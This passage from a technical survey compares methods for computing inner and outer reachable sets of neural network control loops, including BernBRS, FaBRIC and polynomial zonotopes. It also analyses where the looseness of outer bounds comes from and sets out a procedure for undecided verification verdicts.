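Albool and Shoukry measure precision with two ratios, both of which equal 1 for an exact result. The inner ratio is the volume of the inner approximation divided by the true volume, and the outer ratio is the true volume divided by the volume of the outer approximation. They estimate the volumes by sampling.

An initial 859 trials on random networks with two inputs found no point on the wrong side of either bound. The main experiment had 108 runs on image classifiers with 784 or 3,072 inputs and up to 2.3 million parameters. In each run, the input set was a small box around an image. The target required one label's score to exceed the others by at least the median margin in the box, so the true preimage filled about half of the box.

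The baseline was the method from *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), which finds outer approximations with tools for forward network analysis. Albool and Shoukry adapted it to Bernstein networks and added a corresponding inner approximation. Given about the same time as BernBRS, the baseline had an inner ratio of 0 in all 108 runs, and in 105 of them its outer approximation was the whole box. It made a median of 4,095 splits, versus about 400 for BernBRS, but it splits only inputs. 4,095 splits halve a typical piece about 12 times, so even on the smaller images, at least 772 of the 784 inputs keep their full range.

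BernBRS did better, but its inner ratio fell as the networks became wider. The following averages are for networks with four hidden layers:

| Images | Training | Width 100 | Width 300 | Width 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | limited slopes | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Handwritten digits | certified | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Traffic signs | limited slopes | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Traffic signs | certified | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
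| CIFAR-10 objects | limited slopes | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | certified | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The first kind of training limits how steep the activations can be and how unevenly the weight matrices between hidden layers can stretch their inputs. The second penalises wrong classifications anywhere in a box around each training image. It is meant to make networks easier to certify, but it produced much worse ratios at large widths. On the widest CIFAR-10 network trained this way, the outer ratio was 0.51, hardly better than the 0.5 from returning the whole box. Every network got about the same number of splits, so the decline is partly due to the budget. In the trials with two inputs, raising the budget to 32,000 patterns restored both ratios to 0.90.

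Albool and Shoukry did not compare BernBRS with PREMAP or Invprop because the published versions of those tools do not handle Bernstein activations.

### Which states make a simulated robot fall

BernBRS can also handle a closed loop if the loop can be written as one network. Albool and Shoukry did this for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state variables and 6 control inputs. They trained a Bernstein controller with one layer of 128 neurons and ran it 50 times. The robot fell in eight runs, and they analysed five of these falls.

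For each fall, they replaced the simulator with a linear approximation along the recorded run. A linear plant step merges with the first weight matrix of the next controller step, so each control step adds two layers to the combined network. Extra neurons that return their input unchanged carry the state forward without loosening the bounds. Twenty control steps, which cover one second, give a network with 40 layers.

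The target was a forward tilt of at least one radian shortly after the robot tipped over. For each fall, the program computed the preimage in two boxes, one wide and one thin, around the recorded state at each of the 20 preceding steps. The 200 runs took 12.4 hours in total on graphics processors. The model is certain to fall from any state in the inner approximation and certain not to meet the target from any state outside the outer approximation. No sampled state contradicted either bound. In a check on 185 boxes, the baseline's inner approximation was smaller than BernBRS's every time, even when the baseline ran longer.

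All these guarantees are for the linear model. The real dynamics change abruptly when feet touch or leave the ground, and a linear approximation along one run cannot reproduce this. In the model, some state variables grow to about a million, far beyond what a running robot could reach. For one of the falls, the path used for the approximation also differed from the recorded states by up to 1.6 times the half-width of the thin box. Albool and Shoukry replayed states from the inner approximation in the original simulator but give no success rate, so it remains unclear how well the guarantees hold outside the linear model.

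### Outer bounds for nonlinear loops

For a nonlinear plant, FaBRIC writes one step of the closed loop as a mixed-integer linear program that encodes the ReLU controller and encloses each nonlinear function of the plant in a union of small polyhedra. The constraints require the next state to lie in the target and the current state to lie in an operating domain, a large box in which the system is supposed to stay. Minimising and maximising each current state variable under these constraints gives a box that contains the may set.

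This first box is usually far too large, because the enclosure of the plant must cover the whole operating domain. FaBRIC therefore uses the box as a smaller domain, encloses the plant again and repeats the calculation. It stops when a round shrinks the volume by less than about one percent, or after ten rounds.

For example, suppose the next state is x², the domain is [0, 4] and the target is [0, 1], so the true set of starting states is [0, 1]. Since x² is convex, it lies on or above its tangent at 4, which is 8x − 16. The next state can therefore be at most 1 only if 8x − 16 ≤ 1, or x ≤ 2.125. Using the tangent at 2.125 lowers the upper bound on x to 1.30, and using the tangent at 1.30 lowers it to 1.03.

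The idea comes from DRIP, an earlier method for linear plants, and FaBRIC's version for nonlinear plants is called DRiPy. The experiments compare it with HyBReach-MILP, the mixed-integer method from *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*. Both work back five steps from the avoid set, the paper's term for the unsafe set, and encode all five in one program. The table shows the running times and volumes for the medium-sized controllers:

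| Plant (state variables) | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, one round | DRiPy, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA (4) | 1.1 s, 0.139 | 2.6 s, 0.157 | 5.2 s, 0.041 |
| Unicycle (4) | 4,981 s, 1,700 | 55 s, 151 | 125 s, 42 |
| Attitude control (6) | 1,903 s, 373,000 | 91 s, 25,700 | 1,060 s, 125 |

On TORA, the cart with a rotating weight, HyBReach-MILP is faster and, without repetition, tighter, because it describes the plant more precisely. On the other two plants, its programs often hit the 900-second time limit. The solver then returns the best bound it has proved so far, which partly explains the huge volumes.

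For attitude control, HyBReach-MILP's box fills 63 percent of the operating domain. DRiPy's repeated rounds reduce the volume by a factor of about 3,000, but the final box is still about eight times as wide as the avoid set, on average across the six variables. It is unknown how much of the extra width is slack, since the true set could also be larger than the avoid set.

These bounds are valid only for runs that stay in the operating domain. For the unicycle, the domain printed in the paper limits the speed to 1, but the runs start at 1.5, so at least one of these values is probably a misprint.

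### Inner bounds from forward checks

*BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) describes an early method for computing inner approximations of the must set in nonlinear loops. It builds on robustness analysis for image classifiers, which measures how far an input can move before the label may change. The equivalent for a closed loop is how far a starting state can move before the next state may leave the goal. In the example with next state x/2 + w, the starting state 1 can move by 0.5 in either direction, which gives the whole must set [0.5, 1.5]. For a nonlinear plant, *BURNS* encloses the dynamics from outside and solves mixed-integer programs. Extra behaviour in the enclosure can only make the inner set smaller, so the result remains valid.

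FaBRIC takes the same approach as *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* and looks inside an outer box for a smaller one whose forward outer bound stays in the goal. This forward check is the proof, so the smaller box can come from any heuristic. FaBRIC tests three:

- SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre, with a separate factor for each variable, and runs a forward check at every trial size.
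- CRISP samples starts in the outer box, keeps those that pass a forward check and proposes the largest box within their convex hull.
- CLEAN proposes the largest box that contains none of the samples that failed.

In this example, the network with the peak at x = 0.5 runs in a loop, with its output as the next state, and the goal is [0, 0.1]. The true set of starting states is [−1, 0.1] together with [0.9, 1], so the best outer box is [−1, 1]. SHARP shrinks this box around 0 and ends with about [−0.1, 0.1]. The convex hull in CRISP includes the failing states between the two parts of the true set, so CRISP's proposal fails the forward check. CLEAN is flexible enough to find nearly all of [−1, 0.1], but it requires solving a mixed-integer program with several binary variables for each failed sample.

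The experiments again used five steps, but worked back from the goal. The results are for the same medium-sized controllers:

| Plant | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 33 s, 0.00064 | 7 s, 0.00002 | 9 s, 0.00038 | 7 s, 0.000002 |
| Unicycle | 1,524 s, no volume | 126 s, 0.0059 | 117 s, 0.034 | 36 s, 0.015 |
| Attitude control | failed | 18,528 s, 0.00013 | 5,724 s, 0.00067 | 14,280 s, 0.00045 |

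BURNS found the largest sets on TORA but no sets with positive volume on the other two plants. It samples the whole operating domain, and in six dimensions even 50 million samples rarely land in the inner set. FaBRIC samples only the outer set, which is much smaller than the domain. The comparison uses a reimplementation of BURNS, and the sets BURNS found did not go through the forward check.

CRISP was the most reliable of the three search methods, although CLEAN found a larger set for the largest unicycle controller. For attitude control, run time rose to more than an hour and a half with CRISP and more than five hours with SHARP. In six dimensions, volume falls quickly as a box narrows, so the small volumes make the results look worse than they are. CRISP's box for attitude control is on average about 0.3 wide in each variable, compared with 1 for the goal.

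These volumes and the outer volumes in the previous table are for different targets, so subtracting one from the other does not give the gap between the inner and outer sets. For attitude control, the goal has more than 2,000 times the volume of the avoid set. The disturbance matters less, because the only nonzero one listed changes the unicycle's rate of acceleration by at most 0.0001, so the may and must sets of a single target would be almost the same. FaBRIC computes an outer set for the goal before it searches for an inner one. The volume of that outer set would allow a direct comparison, but the paper does not report it.

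### Shrinking the target by the error

The Minkowski difference, which Wetzlinger and colleagues use for forward sets, also works for backward sets. One replaces the nonlinear plant with a linear model and shrinks the target by the model's largest possible error. Every starting state that the linear model sends into the shrunken target also reaches the original target under the nonlinear plant.

In 2025, Zhang, Winn and colleagues combined this idea with ReLU networks in *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*. They represent the network exactly as a union of constrained zonotopes, one for each feasible pattern of active neurons. They first enclose the plant and compute an outer set. They then linearise the plant at the centre of that set, bound the linearisation error over the set, and work back from a shrunken target to compute the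 inner set. A tighter outer set reduces the error bound, which enlarges the inner set.

The method has a different purpose from FaBRIC. An additional control input can correct the network's command at each step, and the method looks for starting states from which some sequence of corrections leads to the target. Zhang and colleagues then compute the smallest such corrections. They tested the method on a Dubins car with a ten-neuron network. All simulated runs from the three-step inner set reached the target. For ten steps, they chose a starting state from which the car reached the target only with corrections.

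The number of zonotopes can grow quickly with each step. The program can discard all but a sample of them from the inner set, which stays valid when parts are dropped, but dropping parts of the outer set would make it invalid.

### Meeting in the middle

FaBRIC combines forward and backward analysis by dividing a horizon of T steps into F forward steps from the starting box and B backward steps from the target. The system reaches the goal if the forward outer set at step F lies inside the inner must set. It is safe if the forward sets do not intersect the unsafe set up to step F and the set at step F does not intersect the outer may sets for the remaining steps.

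The published experiments use only a few backward steps: 5 of 20 for TORA, 3 of 50 for the unicycle and 2 of 10 for attitude control. The forward part already uses most of the horizon because a backward step usually costs more. A purely forward analysis proves both properties in one run, while FaBRIC needs a separate run for each. These are the times for the largest controllers:

| Plant | Forward only | FaBRIC, goal | FaBRIC, safety | FaBRIC, total |
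|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s | 25.6 s |
| Unicycle | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s | 793 s |
| Attitude control | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s | 14,841 s |

For the unicycle, FaBRIC is more than seven times as fast on each property and 3.7 times as fast on both together. With the two smaller controllers, the combined speedup is about 2.2. For TORA, the backward steps take longer than the entire forward analysis, and FaBRIC takes almost eight times as long. For attitude control, it speeds up the safety proof, but the slow search for an inner set loses more time than this saves.

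The speedup on the unicycle is surprisingly large for an analysis that replaces only three of fifty forward steps, possibly because the last forward steps take by far the longest to compute. FaBRIC also divides the forward steps into blocks of ten and a final block of seven, which may also affect the time. The experiments do not separate the two effects, and finding the best division between forward and backward steps remains future work.

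## Where the looseness of the outer bound comes from

Loose outer bounds caused some of the "unknown" verdicts in the 2026 competition. To tighten such a bound, an engineer needs to know which part of the calculation causes the slack. There are four main sources:

- Network relaxation: the program replaces each activation with simpler bounds, such as the triangle around a ReLU.
- Plant enclosure: the program bounds the nonlinear terms of the plant and the error of each time step.
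- Lost dependence: the program treats the command as if it did not depend on the state.
- Re-enclosure: after each step, the program simplifies the set of states, for example to a box, and continues from the simplified set.

### Lost dependence between state and command

In a loop with the next state x⁺ = x + u, the controller u = −0.5x and a state x in [−1, 1], the next state is 0.5x, so the true set of next states is [−0.5, 0.5]. If a program first computes the range of u, [−0.5, 0.5], and then treats u as a free input with that range, it gets [−1.5, 1.5]. The next state could be 1.5 only if u were +0.5 at x = 1, but the controller gives −0.5 there.

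Everything else in this calculation is exact, so all the slack comes from lost dependence. The slack compounds, with the computed set growing by half at each step while the true set shrinks by half. After ten steps, the computed set is about 58 times the starting width, and the true set is about a thousandth of the starting width.

The remedy is to insert the controller's formula into the plant equation before computing any range. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) does this for linear plants. Back-substitution gives linear bounds on the command in terms of the state, for example −0.5x − 0.1 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.1. The next state then lies between 0.5x − 0.1 and 0.5x + 0.1, so the outer set is [−0.6, 0.6] and the only remaining slack is the relaxation error of 0.1.

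Everett and colleagues report a tenfold reduction in conservatism in half the computing time, compared with an earlier method based on semidefinite programming. Their linear programs give looser bounds than the earlier method but run much faster, and the researchers use part of the saved time to split the starting set. The tenfold reduction therefore does not measure the value of dependence.

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, extend the idea to nonlinear plants and compare three ways of combining plant and controller. Their example has a linear controller:

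x₁′ = −2x₁ + x₂, x₂′ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, u = −3x₁ − 3x₂.

The task is to find boxes |x₁| ≤ a, |x₂| ≤ b that no run can leave. This requires x₂′ ≤ 0 everywhere on the edge x₂ = b.

| Commands considered on the edge x₂ = b | Largest x₂′ | Boxes proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every command that occurs anywhere in the box | 4a + b | none |
| Only commands that occur on this edge | 4a − 5b | 0.5b ≤ a ≤ 1.25b |
| The exact command at each state | 2a − 5b | 0.5b ≤ a ≤ 2.5b |

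The first method fails completely, although the plant is stable even without a controller. The second, which Jafarpour and colleagues call interconnection-based, uses the fact that a run can only leave through an edge. It still bounds x₁ and −3x₁ separately, which gives 4a instead of 2a. The third method, called interaction-based, adds the two terms before bounding them.

The interaction-based method replaces the neural network's exact command with linear bounds. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that, with a linear plant, this method is never looser than the interconnection-based method. With a nonlinear plant it can be looser, because it also needs bounds on the plant's derivatives. In a 1.5-second test with a vehicle model, the interaction-based method was more accurate at first and less accurate later, which they attribute to worsening derivative bounds. Intersecting the results of the two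 methods gives a set at least as tight as either.

Keeping the dependence also takes more computing time. For a platoon of 50 vehicles with 200 state variables, the interconnection-based method took 2.4 seconds and the interaction-based method took 46 seconds. The interaction-based method gave tighter sets in the plotted case of nine vehicles.

### Keeping the dependence with shared symbols

Zonotopes preserve linear dependence because the state and the command share symbols. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) also allows powers and products of the symbols, so a set can have curved edges. It approximates each neuron by a quadratic function and adds an interval for the error. The command is then a polynomial in the state's symbols.

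Suppose the controller in x⁺ = x + u is a single ReLU, u = −ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1]. The next state is x for negative x and 0 otherwise.

| Representation of the command | Range of the next state |
|---|---|
| Interval | [−2, 1] |
| Zonotope | [−1, 0.5] |
| Polynomial zonotope | [−1, 0.25] |
| Exact | [−1, 0] |

Most of the slack disappears when the command shares a symbol with the state, and the rest comes from the relaxation of the ReLU. However, computing a range from a polynomial zonotope can lose dependence again. Exact ranges would take too long to compute for every neuron, so Kochdumper and colleagues bound each term separately. In this example, that gives [−1, 0.5], which is no tighter than the zonotope's range.

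Kochdumper and colleagues implemented the method in CORA and compared its running times with published times for other tools. For TORA with a ReLU controller, CORA took 13 seconds and JuliaReach took 2,040. For a unicycle, CORA took 3 seconds and JuliaReach took 93, but for cruise control JuliaReach was faster, taking 1 second to CORA's 2. They say that JuliaReach lost dependencies when it converted its curved sets to zonotopes. The comparison does not isolate this effect, because the tools also differ in other ways and each tool's developers chose its settings.

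### The plant's formula matters too

An enclosure of the plant can lose the dependence between terms within a single formula. The expressions (x₁ + x₂)² and x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² are equal, but with both variables in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] for the first and [−2, 4] for the second.

No single method is best for every plant. Jafarpour and colleagues compare several on two functions, with both variables in [−0.1, 0.1]:

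| Method | (x₁ + x₂)² | x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [0, 0.04] | [−0.22, 0.22] |
| Derivative bounds, starting at the centre | [−0.08, 0.08] | [−0.24, 0.24] |
| Derivative bounds, starting at a corner | [−0.12, 0.16] | [−0.18, 0.22] |

Interval arithmetic is exact for the first function. The corner method is exact for the second because that function increases in both variables.

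### Choosing an approximation for each neuron

For a ReLU with an input between l < 0 and u > 0, one of the quadratic functions that Kochdumper and colleagues use is

g(x) = u(x − l)²/(u − l)².

On [−1, 1], the ReLU minus g lies between −0.25 and 0, an error interval of width 0.25. The strip between two parallel lines is twice as wide. On [−0.1, 1], however, the quadratic error has a width of 0.21 and the strip only 0.09. Which approximation is tighter therefore depends on the neuron's input range.

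CORA can compute several approximations and automatically keep the one with the smallest error. But quadratic terms make the description of the set larger at every layer. For the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratic functions in the first two layers and linear ones in the rest. They list choosing the functions automatically for each layer as future work.

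A large error in a neuron that barely affects the command does little to loosen the outer bound, so a refinement rule should weigh each error by its effect on the output, not only by its size.

### Dividing the network's gap among its neurons

Albool and Shoukry derive such a weighting for BernBRS, their method for bounding sets of starting states. Suppose a network has one hidden layer and the output y = Σ a_j σ(z_j), where z_j is the input of neuron j. Enclose each activation between two parallel lines,

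s_j z_j + p_j ≤ σ(z_j) ≤ s_j z_j + q_j,

and let d_j = q_j − p_j be the relaxation width. Depending on the sign of a_j, back-substitution uses one of these lines for the upper bound U on the output and the other for the lower bound L. Both bounds contain the same linear terms a_j s_j z_j, which cancel on subtraction. What remains is the sum of |a_j|·d_j.

In a deeper network, each z_j is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, so the same replacement continues back to the input. Let λ_j be the factor by which the output of neuron j enters the bounds. One obtains it by multiplying the weights and slopes along each path from the neuron to the output and adding up the paths. Then

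U(x) − L(x) = Σ |λ_j|·d_j,

where the sum runs over all neurons in all layers. Each term is the sensitivity of the output to one neuron times that neuron's relaxation width. The identity relies on the parallel lines. With different slopes above and below, as in CROWN, the linear terms need not cancel.

The sum also limits how far the outer range can overshoot the true maximum. At the input where U is largest, the true output is at least L, which is lower than U by exactly this sum. The same limit holds at the minimum.

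For the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) on [−1, 1], the relaxation widths are 0.5 and 0.375. Both sensitivities have absolute value 1, so the gap between U and L is 0.875. Doubling the second weight changes the ranking:

| | y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) | y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Term of the first neuron | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Term of the second neuron | 0.375 | 0.75 |
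| Gap before splitting | 0.875 | 1.25 |
| Largest gap after splitting the first neuron | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Largest gap after splitting the second neuron | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Splitting a neuron here means dividing the inputs where its ReLU switches on. In both networks, it is better to split the neuron with the larger term. In the second network, choosing by relaxation width alone would select the wrong neuron.

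BernBRS applies this to polynomial activations. Halving a neuron's input interval cuts its relaxation width to about a quarter, so the program scores each neuron at three quarters of its term. It scores each input variable by how much it estimates that halving the variable's range would reduce the sum of the terms. If an input has the highest score, the program splits that input. If a neuron has the highest score, the program selects neurons in descending order of score until they account for 80 percent of the total, then restricts them together where this is worthwhile.

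The identity covers the network but not the plant. In the experiment with the simulated runner, the combined network included linear plant steps, which add no terms because they need no relaxation. The sum does not include the difference between the linear model and the simulator. A program that enclosed a nonlinear plant function between parallel lines would add a term of the same form, but Albool and Shoukry do not do this.

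### One step at a time or several together

Even if every single step is exact, re-enclosure adds slack through the wrapping effect. Suppose the closed loop has two state variables p and q and the next state is

((p + q)/2, (p − q)/2).

If p and q both start in [−1, 1], each still ranges over [−1, 1] after one step, although the joint set is now a diamond inside that square. A program that keeps only the square after each step therefore never tightens its bounds. After two steps, however, the true state is (p/2, q/2), and a program that treats both steps as one function gets [−0.5, 0.5] for each variable. After ten steps, the true ranges are [−1/32, 1/32], but the step-by-step program still gives [−1, 1].

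*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* divides existing tools into propagation methods and combinatorial methods. Propagation methods pass a set through the plant and the network in turn. Combinatorial methods encode both in one optimisation problem, using the same variable x for the plant and the network, which preserves the dependence between them. Adding copies of both for later steps also avoids re-enclosing the set between steps.

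Each further step adds constraints, and often integer variables, so the solver may run out of time and return a loose bound, as it did for HyBReach-MILP. Encoding a few steps at a time is a compromise, since re-enclosure then happens only between blocks of steps.

Splitting the starting box also helps, but sometimes less than expected. Jafarpour and colleagues point out that a box method can have an error proportional to the width of the starting box even if it computes the exact range of the plant's rate of change at every moment. Halving the width then only halves the error, whereas for a single function evaluated with derivative bounds, it divides the error by about four.

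### A bound on the growth of the box

The same three researchers bound the accumulated width in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. Their method follows the lower and upper limit of each state variable over time. Let E(t) be the largest distance, over all state variables, between a true run and either limit. Then

E(t) ≤ e^(ct)·E(0) + ℓ_u·ε·(e^(ct) − 1)/c + ℓ_w·ω·(e^(ct) − 1)/c.

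- The first term is the initial width, which expands or contracts at the rate c.
- The second comes from the network verifier. Here ε is the largest distance between the network's true output and the verifier's bounds at any one state, and ℓ_u is the sensitivity of the plant to the command.
- The third comes from the disturbance. Here ω is the largest distance between the actual disturbance and the limits of its range, and ℓ_w is the sensitivity of the plant to it. The theorem as printed repeats ℓ_u in this term, but the proof gives ℓ_w.

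Suppose there is no disturbance, ℓ_u = 1, E(0) = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. After two seconds, the first two terms are 0.74 and 0.32 if c = 1, and 0.014 and 0.043 if c = −1. In the contracting case (c = −1), the initial width soon has little effect, but the verifier keeps adding error, and that term approaches 0.05. Splitting the starting box would then help mainly by tightening the network bounds.

The rate c describes how the box grows, which can differ from the behaviour of the loop. For example, all runs of

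x₁′ = −0.1x₁ + x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ − 0.1x₂

spiral in towards the origin. An upright box around them nevertheless grows at the rate c = 0.9, because the method encloses the rotating set in a new upright box at every moment. A box that starts with a half-width of 0.1 has a half-width of 1.49 after three seconds, while x₁ actually stays within 0.084 of zero. In this case c is positive only because of re-enclosure.

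The rate is hard to compute for a large network, so the paper gives a simpler estimate, the rate of the plant alone plus ℓ_u times the Lipschitz constant of the network bounds. This estimate again ignores the dependence of u on x. If x′ = x + u and u = −2x, the closed loop is x′ = −x, which has rate −1, but the estimate is 1 + 2 = 3. The formula also bounds the width rather than the slack, so it can be large even when the computed box is exact. The theorem assumes a controller that acts continuously, while the experiments use a sampled one.

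The paper's algorithm, ReachMM-CG, splits pieces as it runs. At each control step it follows a piece for a fraction of the interval and extrapolates how wide the piece will become. If the predicted width exceeds a limit, the algorithm goes back and halves the piece in every variable. To save time, it can reuse the larger piece's network bounds on the smaller pieces.

The researchers tested it on a vehicle with four state variables over 1.25 seconds. Each row allows at most two levels of splitting:

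| When the program splits | Network bounds computed on | Time | Final volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | first-level pieces | 1.85 s | 1.99 |
| During the run, width limit 0.2 | first-level pieces | 1.58 s | 1.69 |
| At the start | second-level pieces | 4.27 s | 0.80 |
| During the run, width limit 0.2 | second-level pieces | 3.33 s | 0.79 |
| During the run, width limit 0.25 | second-level pieces | 2.64 s | 0.99 |

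Splitting during the run saved time but had little effect on the volume once the program computed network bounds on the smallest pieces. The wider limit gave a faster but looser result. On a linear system with two state variables, ReachMM-CG obtained a final area of 0.0075 in 0.8 seconds. The best result from another group's tool was 0.010 in 3.1 seconds, using ReachLP with 16 uniform pieces.

### Replacing one component at a time

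The growth formula gives only upper limits on what each source contributes. A substitution test is more direct. One replaces a single component's enclosure with an exact or much finer one, keeps everything else the same, and measures how much the outer set shrinks. For a ReLU controller, an exact encoding can replace the relaxation. For the plant, one can use more pieces or a higher Taylor order. Shared symbols can restore dependence between state and command, and encoding several steps together removes re-enclosure between them. The test does not require knowing the true reachable set.

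The vehicle experiment contains one such comparison. When the program splits at the start, both levels of network bounds use the same 256 pieces, and only the network bounds differ. Computing these bounds on the smaller pieces reduced the box's volume from 1.99 to 0.80, making it about 20 percent narrower per variable on average. The network bounds therefore caused at least that much of the width.

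Jafarpour and colleagues come closest to testing the sources of looseness systematically. For a similar vehicle model, one of their comparisons changes only how the program combines the plant and network bounds, and another changes only the bounds on the plant's derivatives. Both changes made the sets visibly tighter. But they do not replace the network relaxation alone or remove re-enclosure, and they plot the results without measuring how much of the slack comes from each source. Everett and colleagues compare whole methods that differ in several components at once, as do Kochdumper and colleagues.

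Even a complete set of tests may not give contributions that add up to the total slack. In the loop x⁺ = x + u with u = −0.5x, suppose the network verifier's bounds are 0.1 too wide on each side at every step. Starting from [−1, 1], the half-width of the outer set after three steps is:

| Dependence | Network bounds off by 0.1 | Exact network bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | 3.85 | 3.375 |
| Kept | 0.30 | 0.125 |

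The true half-width is 0.125, so the total slack is 3.725. Exact network bounds alone remove 0.475, and keeping the dependence alone removes 3.55. These add up to 4.025, more than the total, because lost dependence also magnifies the network error from earlier steps. If the program already keeps the dependence, exact network bounds remove the remaining 0.175.

Removing one source of looseness can also have no effect until another is removed. For the two-neuron network, interval arithmetic already uses the exact range of each neuron, so describing the neurons more precisely does not tighten the bound as long as the program treats their outputs as independent. Once the program links the outputs through the shared input x, replacing the triangle relaxation with an exact description of the neurons does tighten the bound.

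A finer setting can also change two sources of looseness at once. On benchmark B1, RINO's shorter time steps reduced the Taylor remainder but added re-enclosures, and the outer set became looser. With four components, each either replaced or not, testing every combination takes 16 runs and would show how much each replacement helps alone and with the others.

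## What the gap says about a failed verification

When the outer approximation reaches into the unsafe set and the inner one does not, either the controller is unsafe or the outer approximation is too loose. In the paper on RINO, Goubault and Putot write that the two approximations together "allow to assess the conservatism of the approximations". The gap between them measures their combined looseness, but to dismiss an alarm, the engineer has to know how loose the outer approximation is on its own.

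### Dividing the gap at one endpoint

For one state variable, let o be the upper end of the outer interval, i the upper end of the inner interval and r the true maximum. Then

o − i = (o − r) + (r − i),

so the gap is the outer slack plus the inner slack. Neither can be negative, and therefore neither can exceed the gap. A gap of 0.01 proves that the outer bound is at most 0.01 too high. With a gap of 0.5, the outer slack could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

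Suppose values above a limit L are unsafe. The verdict is undecided when i ≤ L < o. The true maximum can then lie on either side of L, as in the first section's example, however wide or narrow the gap is. For the loop x − 0.5·tanh(x) with starts in [0, 1], the mean-value theorem gave an inner end i of 0.519 and an outer end o of 0.664, and the true maximum is 0.619. The verdict is therefore undecided for both L = 0.6 and L = 0.65, although the loop is unsafe for the first limit and safe for the second.

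| | Limit 0.65 | Limit 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| True situation | safe | violated |
| Inner end 0.519, outer end 0.664 | undecided | undecided |
| Box halved: inner end 0.584, outer end 0.630 | proved safe | undecided |
| One run from x = 1, ending at 0.619 | no violation found | violation proved |

The gap is 0.145 for both limits, but halving the box shows that one alarm is false, and a single run shows that the other is real.

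The run also limits how much of the gap can come from the outer bound. If a validated run ends at v, the true maximum is at least v, so the outer bound o is at most o − v too high and the inner bound i is at least v − i too low. Here the run from x = 1 shows that the outer bound is at most 0.045 too high and the inner bound is at least 0.100 too low.

A small gap is useful even if the verdict stays undecided, because the true maximum must then be close to the limit. With a gap of 0.01, it is at most 0.01 above or below the limit. Either way, the controller has almost no margin, which may be reason enough to change it.

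If the inner interval is empty, as it often was in RINO's tests, there is no i to subtract, but the value from any validated run can be used instead. The slack also can't exceed the width of the outer interval, because the true range contains at least one value.

### Which bound was loose in practice

For benchmark B1 with the sigmoid controller, the sampled runs suggested that most of RINO's wide gap for x₁ was slack in the inner range. Suppose x₁ had to end below 0.15. Verification would fail because the outer range extends to 0.153, although the inner range extends only to 0.134. An engineer who took the wide gap as a sign of a loose outer bound would dismiss the failure as a false alarm, but the samples suggest that the violation could well be real.

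Comparing two outer bounds on the same set can also show that one of them is loose, without any inner bound. With a shorter time step, RINO's outer upper bound on x₁ rose from 0.153 to 0.175. Since 0.153 is also a valid upper bound, the second bound is at least 0.021 too high.

A comparison in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* can be read the same way. The researchers bounded the position of the tip of a ten-joint robot arm after 100 time steps, starting from uncertain joint velocities. They compared the result with 100,000 simulated runs:

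| Method | Horizontal width | Vertical width |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 0.480 | 0.626 |
| Outer bound, no splitting | 0.841 | 1.226 |
| Outer bound, 64 pieces | 0.812 | 0.976 |
| Outer bound, 512 pieces | 0.735 | 0.900 |

Splitting proves that the first outer bound was at least 0.106 too wide horizontally and 0.326 too wide vertically. The best outer bound is still wider than the range of the simulated runs, by about 0.26 in one direction and 0.27 in the other. The bound may still be too wide, or the runs may have missed extreme positions, since samples rarely come near the corners of a ten-dimensional box.

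The method itself can restrict the inner set. In their 2019 paper, Goubault and Putot analysed a car with two uncertain control gains, the factors that multiply the position error and the speed. When they allowed the gains to vary over time, the gap between the inner and outer sets widened, which they took as a loss of precision. But their inner set covers only control signals that are constant within each time step, which they note can make it a poor approximation.

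### A procedure for undecided cases

These comparisons suggest an order of work for an undecided verdict:

1. Search for a run that violates the requirement, and enclose it rigorously. If this succeeds, the violation is proved.
2. If no run violates the requirement, note the value v of the most extreme validated run. The outer slack is at most o − v.
3. Refine the analysis by splitting the starting box, raising the Taylor order or changing the time step. Keep the tightest outer and inner bounds found so far, because a finer setting can also make a bound looser. Any improvement in the outer bound is slack that the earlier bound had. If the outer bound drops to the limit or below, the alarm was false.
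4. If the outer bound stops improving, replace one component of the analysis at a time with an exact or finer version, as in the substitution test from the previous section.
5. If the most extreme run and the outer bound both close in on the limit, report how small the margin is.

The search comes first because it takes less computation than a proof, as the 2026 competition showed. A failed search is only weak evidence of safety, especially when many starting variables are uncertain.

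A bound that stops improving does not show that the system is borderline, since the refinement may address the wrong quantity. Goubault and colleagues provide an example without a neural network. In the section on the mean-value theorem, they proved for one box of values x that p² − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) stays within fixed limits for every allowed p. To find all such x, their program divides the range of x into pieces and proves for each piece that all of it belongs to the solution, that none of it does, or neither. The table shows the undecided share of the range:

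| Smallest piece | Splitting only x | Splitting x and p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 12.5% |
| 0.01 | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.001 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 6.0% | 0.0% |

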